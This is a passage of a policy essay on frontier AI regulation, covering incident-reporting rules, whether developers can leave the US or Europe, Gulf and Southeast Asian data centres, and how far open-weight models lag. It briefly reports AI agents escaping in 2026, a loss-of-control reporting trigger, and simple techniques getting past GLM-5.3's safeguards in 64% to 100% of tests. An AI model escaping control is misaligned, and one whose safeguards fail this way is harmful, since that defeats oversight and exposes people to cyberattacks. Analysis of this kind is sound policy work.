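Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack, although he has an obvious interest in defending his own bill. The bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Newsom's office answers that lawmakers designed SB 53 to be updated as threats change.

Arnold and Llerena would make developers report a stolen model or a loss of control even if nobody has been hurt. They would also require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or weak security. To limit the burden, a company could send a brief notice during an emergency and the details later, or include less urgent incidents in a periodic report. They also want minimum standards for risk assessments, because a developer that must report only what its assessments find has a reason to look less carefully.

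An earlier reporting trigger might have mattered. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May. If that activity had counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it within 15 days, by 15 June at the latest, a month before Hugging Face announced the attack. But the report would have gone to an emergency office with no power under SB 53 to stop the tests. Arnold and Llerena therefore want regulators to have investigative powers and the authority to update the reporting rules. They also want states to share what they learn about internal models with the federal government, which has more expertise in national security. Some state laws restrict that sharing.

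## Could frontier AI development move out of reach?

Stronger reporting duties help only while developers stay within reach of the regulators who enforce them. People who argue about whether AI companies will "leave" often mean different things by the word. A company that moves its headquarters from San Francisco to Austin leaves a state. If it moves its staff, chips and money to Abu Dhabi, it leaves the country. If it blocks European customers, it leaves a market without moving anything.

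| Departure | What the company moves or gives up | What it escapes | What still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| From California to another state | Offices and staff | California's local rules on premises and employment | SB 53, which covers developers wherever they are based; federal law; the EU AI Act |
| From the United States | Staff, chips, model weights and money | American rules on development, if it also gives up American customers | Export controls on American chips; the rules of each country where it sells |
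| From the EU market | European customers | Most of the AI Act | American law |

### Why an American developer probably can't leave the country

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could easily stop a developer from emigrating, and probably would. Redwood, an AI safety group, imagines a company that wants to free itself from the US government altogether. Such a company could not keep renting American data centres, because the government could order their owners to cut it off. It would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property with it, and it would meet an obstacle at each step:

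1. **Chips.** The Export Administration Regulations cover AI chips, and the president can change which items they restrict. Carrying a restricted chip out of the country counts as an export even if the company still owns it.
2. **Money and model weights.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The president must first find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, a phrase that officials and courts have read broadly. A company could hardly move without dealing with foreign banks, landlords and governments.
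3. **Secrecy.** Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier developer would need millions. At 3,000 a batch, one million chips would take more than 330 shipments. Hundreds or thousands of employees would also have to know about the plan.
4. **Starting again.** A company that abandoned its American assets would need new data centres, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States. The government could press chipmakers to refuse its orders, because they depend on American equipment and software. Any international bank that wanted American business would have to refuse the company too.

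The president can use either power without a new vote in Congress, and people who violate the restrictions can go to prison. Redwood concludes that developers cannot credibly threaten to emigrate if they are regulated.

In June 2026, the federal government used export controls to keep Claude Fable 5 from foreigners, which supports Redwood's view of the politics. If the government objects to foreign customers, it would probably object more to a developer moving its headquarters abroad.

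The legal argument is weaker for model weights than for chips. Congress excluded "informational materials" from the president's powers under IEEPA, and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exclusion when they stopped the first Trump administration from banning TikTok. A developer could argue that weights are information. The Supreme Court has also ruled that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Redwood replies that tariffs are taxes, while freezing a transaction is the kind of absolute restriction the act was written for. Export controls have a separate legal basis, so the president could block the export of the chips even if a court allowed the weights to leave the country.

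A slow departure would be harder to stop than a sudden one. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a company could leave its existing data centres where they are and build each new one abroad, without any single decision looking like a move out of the country. Redwood expects a gradual move would also provoke a backlash, but it admits it found no good estimates of where each developer's computing power is. The US government has already approved some large foreign projects, although Redwood can fairly answer that American chipmakers profit from those projects and that the developers stay in the US.

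The argument also depends on the president wanting to stop the company from leaving. If Congress passes strict safety rules and the next president dislikes them, that president could block a departure but would not be required to.

Redwood would be wrong if a leading developer moved its controlling company and most of its new computing power abroad and the federal government allowed the move. One approved data centre in a friendly country would not prove Redwood wrong. Even if Redwood is right, keeping a developer in the country does not ensure that anyone supervises it.

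### The Brussels effect

A government can also influence developers based elsewhere by setting terms for selling to customers in its market. Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" because companies often end up following EU rules worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied the idea to the draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They distinguish a de facto effect, in which companies sell their EU-compliant product in other countries, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the law.

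Building on Bradford's work, they expect a de facto effect when the EU market is large and served by multinational companies, the EU's rules are stricter than others, and its regulators are competent. Customers must also keep buying if compliance makes the product somewhat more expensive or worse, because otherwise companies may abandon the European market. Finally, making a separate version for Europe must be expensive.

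The last condition matters most for frontier models. Suppose a developer expects $1 billion in profit from Europe. Complying with the EU's rules would cost $100 million, and selling the compliant model worldwide would lose another $200 million from customers elsewhere who prefer a less cautious model. Building a separate European model would cost $500 million on top of compliance. Complying everywhere would therefore cost the developer $300 million, compared with $600 million for keeping two versions and $1 billion for leaving Europe, so it would comply everywhere.

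If a $20 million filter on European accounts satisfied the rule, the company would add it and change nothing for other users. If complying worldwide cost $2 billion and building a separate model for Europe cost $1.5 billion, the company would leave Europe.

Siegmann and Anderljung call the expensive case "early forking", in which a company changes something fundamental early in development and then has to maintain two sets of technology. A rule about training data or safety training would require early forking, but a rule that chatbots must identify themselves would not. The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for rules on how companies train models than for rules on what users see. Siegmann and Anderljung did see a modest chance that companies would keep chatbot labels everywhere, because removing them could look dishonest.

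They thought the de facto effect was likely for medical devices and some systems for managing workers, and less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. The draft did not class general-purpose models as high-risk, but they thought developers might still adapt those models to EU requirements so that businesses could build compliant products on them.

They also raised the possibility of a "California effect" on federal law. Something like it has begun, since Obernolte and Trahan took most of the safety rules in their June draft from California, New York and Illinois. Such copying doesn't depend on any company's choice of product, and it reduces the incentive to move because the destination may soon have similar rules.

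A large market also gives its regulators power. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic had European business to protect when they answered the Commission's questions about the agents that escaped in summer 2026.

It would be evidence against the Brussels effect if developers sold a carefully tested model in Europe and a materially less tested one elsewhere, year after year. Adding a European privacy notice would not count, because developers can do that without retraining a model.

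### Threats to leave

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the best-known threat to leave on 24 May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reports his remarks at University College London, where he objected that the draft might class models such as GPT-4 as high-risk. "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," he said, adding that there were technical limits to what was possible.

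Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, replied that the rules protected citizens and "cannot be bargained". Two days after the threat, Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

It is hard to tell whether the threat worked. Altman had also told Reuters that he had heard the draft would "get pulled back", and the final Act gave general-purpose models their own duties instead of automatically treating them as high-risk. But other companies and several governments wanted changes too. OpenAI stayed and later signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. In any case, Altman had threatened only to stop serving Europeans, and OpenAI's researchers would have kept working in San Francisco.

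California had a similar episode in 2025, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving the state if officials blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied having such plans, and when Attorney General Bonta accepted the restructuring that October, he announced that the company had committed to stay in California. Moving to Texas would not have freed OpenAI from SB 53, but it might have weakened the special influence that Bonta had because OpenAI began as a charity, so the commitment was worth having.

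A company can easily threaten to leave a jurisdiction, and it has a reason to do so whether or not it intends to go. Its behavior after a rule takes effect is much better evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all still doing business in Europe in late 2026, more than a year after the AI Act's duties for frontier models began. That counts against predictions of an exodus, though fines had been possible for only a few months.

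### Products withheld from Europe

Companies have sometimes kept a product out of a strict market. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. These changes were fairly cheap, and the Italian market was valuable enough for OpenAI to make them.

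Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in about 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Both companies were more worried about privacy law than about catastrophic risk, so these cases show that companies will delay or withhold a product over legal uncertainty, but not how they would respond to a strict safety test.

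Withholding a product from Europe is much easier than moving a laboratory. The company has almost no moving costs and faces no penalty for leaving, so it only has to compare compliance costs with lost European sales. Its engineers and chips stay where they are, so any catastrophic risk from its work remains.

Meta published its models' weights under a licence that withheld rights from companies based in the EU. The licence could not stop anyone from copying the files, so it may have done more to reduce Meta's legal risk than to limit access to the technology.

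So far, market exits have mostly been partial or temporary. The AI Act would have much less reach than its supporters expect if a leading developer stayed out of Europe for years and kept pace with its rivals. If companies keep returning after a few months with a compliant product, the market is working as Bradford predicted.

### Data centres in the Gulf

A developer could also stay American and train its models abroad. The largest project that might allow this is in the United Arab Emirates, where G42, an Emirati AI company, is building a campus with American partners. The full project would have 5 gigawatts of capacity, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster, and its first 200 megawatts were due to come online in 2026.

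Even that first part would be large enough to train a frontier model. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 200 megawatts can run 100,000 chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, those chips would pass SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. The whole 1-gigawatt cluster could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 58 days. However, a developer would need much of that capacity for experiments and customers, and the partners have emphasised serving the UAE's government and businesses.

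Saudi Arabia's announced plans with Amazon are smaller. Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business and Humain, a company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, plan up to 50 megawatts of capacity in the country's first AI zone by 2028. On the same assumptions, 50 megawatts could train a model with 10²⁶ operations in about four months.

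Moving carries security risks and practical constraints, however. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. According to The Straits Times, Emirati officials now expect to spread later phases across the country and are considering underground sites, air defences and facilities inside mountains. G42 says that work is progressing as planned. Electricity is another constraint. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

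Financial ties with the Gulf are growing too. According to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026), OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and government services, and Gulf funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A large investor could encourage a company to build more in the region, but the company would still be subject to American law.

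Washington also set terms for the Emirati project. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. The Gulf sites fit Redwood's argument better than they first appear to, because they have American permission and depend on American suppliers.

A Californian company that trained a model in Abu Dhabi would still be subject to SB 53, which applies wherever the data centre is. But enforcement would be harder. An American official who suspected that a model was out of control could ask a local court for an order against a data centre in Texas, but would need Emirati cooperation or the developer's compliance to shut down one in Abu Dhabi. Training abroad would do much more to weaken a future law that licensed data centres.

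If American developers moved their largest training runs to the Gulf and American regulators couldn't inspect or stop them there, the move would create a real territorial gap in oversight. Gulf sites matter much less for safety if they mainly run models for customers, or if developers give American officials the same access there as at home.

### Foreign law on Saudi soil

Saudi Arabia has proposed letting foreign law govern some of the data centres it hosts. The idea comes from "data embassies", which Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* describes as data centres in one country under the legal control of another. The paper traces the first to a 2017 agreement that let Estonia keep data in Luxembourg.

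The Saudi draft, called the Global AI Hub Law, went out for public comment in April 2025. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) describes three kinds of hub. A foreign government, or "Guest Country", would run a Private Hub for itself. An authorised company would run an Extended Hub under the Guest Country's laws and could serve other customers from it. A local provider would run a Virtual Hub, and a foreign state would have jurisdiction over what it hosted.

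*Shaping the future of data sovereignty*, by the international law firm CMS, explains that the proposal is meant to attract investment by assuring data owners that their data can stay under their home country's jurisdiction. Such a hub would be nearly the opposite of a regulatory haven, because an American developer using it under American law would still be subject to the law that applied at home.

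Supervision could still fail if a Guest Country had no AI law, or had one but no inspectors in Riyadh. Saudi officials could then treat the site as foreign, while the foreign government treated it as too far away to supervise. Neither would take responsibility for the site, even though the whole building was under some government's jurisdiction.

The risk is hypothetical for now. The draft deals with control over data, and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* notes that it has not become law and, despite its name, does not propose rules for AI. A version that covered model training would need to require one government to carry out inspections and the other to admit the inspectors.

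### Chinese training runs in Southeast Asia

Chinese companies have already moved training across borders, though for a different reason. American export controls restrict the sale of the best Nvidia chips to China, but data centres in Malaysia and Singapore rent them out. In June 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. Their company had rented about 300 servers there to train a model on the data on those drives. That November, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the Chinese companies training their newest models in Southeast Asia.

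This was generally legal at the time because American rules controlled where the chips went more tightly than who could rent them. The Biden administration had written a broader rule on the global spread of AI chips, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025.

The Malaysian episode shows how easily training can move once somebody else has built the data centre. The engineers moved neither their company nor any chips. But 300 servers are a small cluster. With eight chips each and the same speed as before, they would take about four months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and more than three years to reach California's. A company can carry its data abroad in a suitcase, but to train a frontier model there it also has to find an operator willing to rent it a very large data centre.

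The Chinese companies went abroad to reach better hardware, so their choice is weak evidence about whether developers flee safety rules. But it shows that restrictions can move an activity to places where the government that imposed them has less control. It also partly supports Redwood, since even companies trying to get around American controls had to go where American-designed chips were, and Washington can put pressure on the countries that host those chips.

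### Gas turbines on both sides of a state line

Leaving an American state is much easier than leaving the country, and a company can also move just part of an operation. xAI did something like this with the power supply for its data centres around Memphis, Tennessee, though the dispute there is about air permits, not the safety of its models.

xAI opened its first Memphis data centre in 2024 and ran gas turbines there without an air permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project, counted 35 turbines in aerial images in spring 2025. xAI relied on an exemption for temporary equipment. In July 2025 the county health department gave it a permit for 15 turbines.

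For its second Memphis data centre, xAI installed turbines at a former power station in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. Mississippi's environmental regulator treated them as temporary and let them run for up to a year without a permit. The company then applied to install 41 permanent turbines.

The Southaven turbines in Mississippi supply a data centre in Tennessee, and their exhaust can drift back over the border. This resembles the siting of coal plants near downwind state lines, but xAI also had a practical reason to choose the site, which had previously been a power station. Tennessee's regulator had also tolerated turbines without a permit, and nobody outside the company can say whether it would have chosen Mississippi if officials in both states had treated it the same way. The federal Clean Air Act applied in both states, so the dispute was largely about how local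 officials enforced it.

The case is weak evidence about AI safety law, because neither state had a frontier AI law to escape and moving turbines doesn't change who trains the model or how. It does show that a developer in a hurry will build where it can get electricity soonest and may start before regulators have finished. A state law on how data centres operate could push new ones into neighbouring states, but SB 53 gives developers no such reason to move.

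To test whether strict rules drive AI development to other states, researchers could compare the construction of new data centres in neighbouring states before and after one of them passed a strict rule on training. If construction shifted towards the lenient state by more than electricity prices, land and tax breaks could explain, that would be good evidence of relocation. A few headquarters moving to Texas would be poor evidence, because companies move there for many reasons.

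### When other developers catch up

A country could keep all its developers at home and still fail to contain a dangerous ability, because developers elsewhere may reach it too. Strict rules at home could then shift dangerous development abroad even if no developer moves. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the best public measure of how quickly others catch up, and the strongest ones are Chinese.

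*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each leading open model's lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

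Other estimates are a little longer. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index between January and May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Public benchmarks may therefore overstate how well some open models handle new problems.

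The lag is longer in cybersecurity than in general, but it has been shrinking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute puts two Chinese models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a lag of 6 to 7 months for Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model.

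GLM-5.3 is an example of that lag. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but outsiders have found similar abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

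A temporary lead over open-weight models has value if defenders use it to find vulnerabilities and get the repairs to users before the lead ends. During the five months of restricted access to Mythos Preview, trusted organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Uren (2026) therefore went too far in arguing in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that progress in open-weight models undercut the case for restricting access to closed ones.

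Anthropic's restriction probably did not cause Zhipu to build GLM-5.3, since the company had its own reasons to develop it. The case is therefore better evidence of how soon a restriction in one country loses its effect than of displacement. On Raschka's figures, a rule that delayed every new American release by three months would let the best open model roughly match the best public one, though it would still trail the models inside American companies. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If their internal models are about two months ahead, as METR estimated, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about five months behind the best internal models.

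Catching up is also easier than leading, because followers can see which methods worked and can train on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). If Chinese developers rely heavily on either advantage, slowing the leader would slow them too, so strict American rules would shrink the American lead less than the lag suggests. If they don't, a three-month delay could put them ahead within a year.

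National rules can do little to limit the spread of open-weight models, because no government can recall weights that people have already copied. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have stopped American companies from publishing weights, but not Chinese companies such as Zhipu and Moonshot, unless China agreed to similar limits.

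If one country's rules ever slowed its developers substantially, foreign developers' lag behind them would be a good test of displacement. The fear would be justified if foreign developers kept up their pace, closed the gap and moved ahead. If they slowed down too and the gap stayed about the same, they were following the leader, and a country that slowed its own developers would also slow foreign ones.
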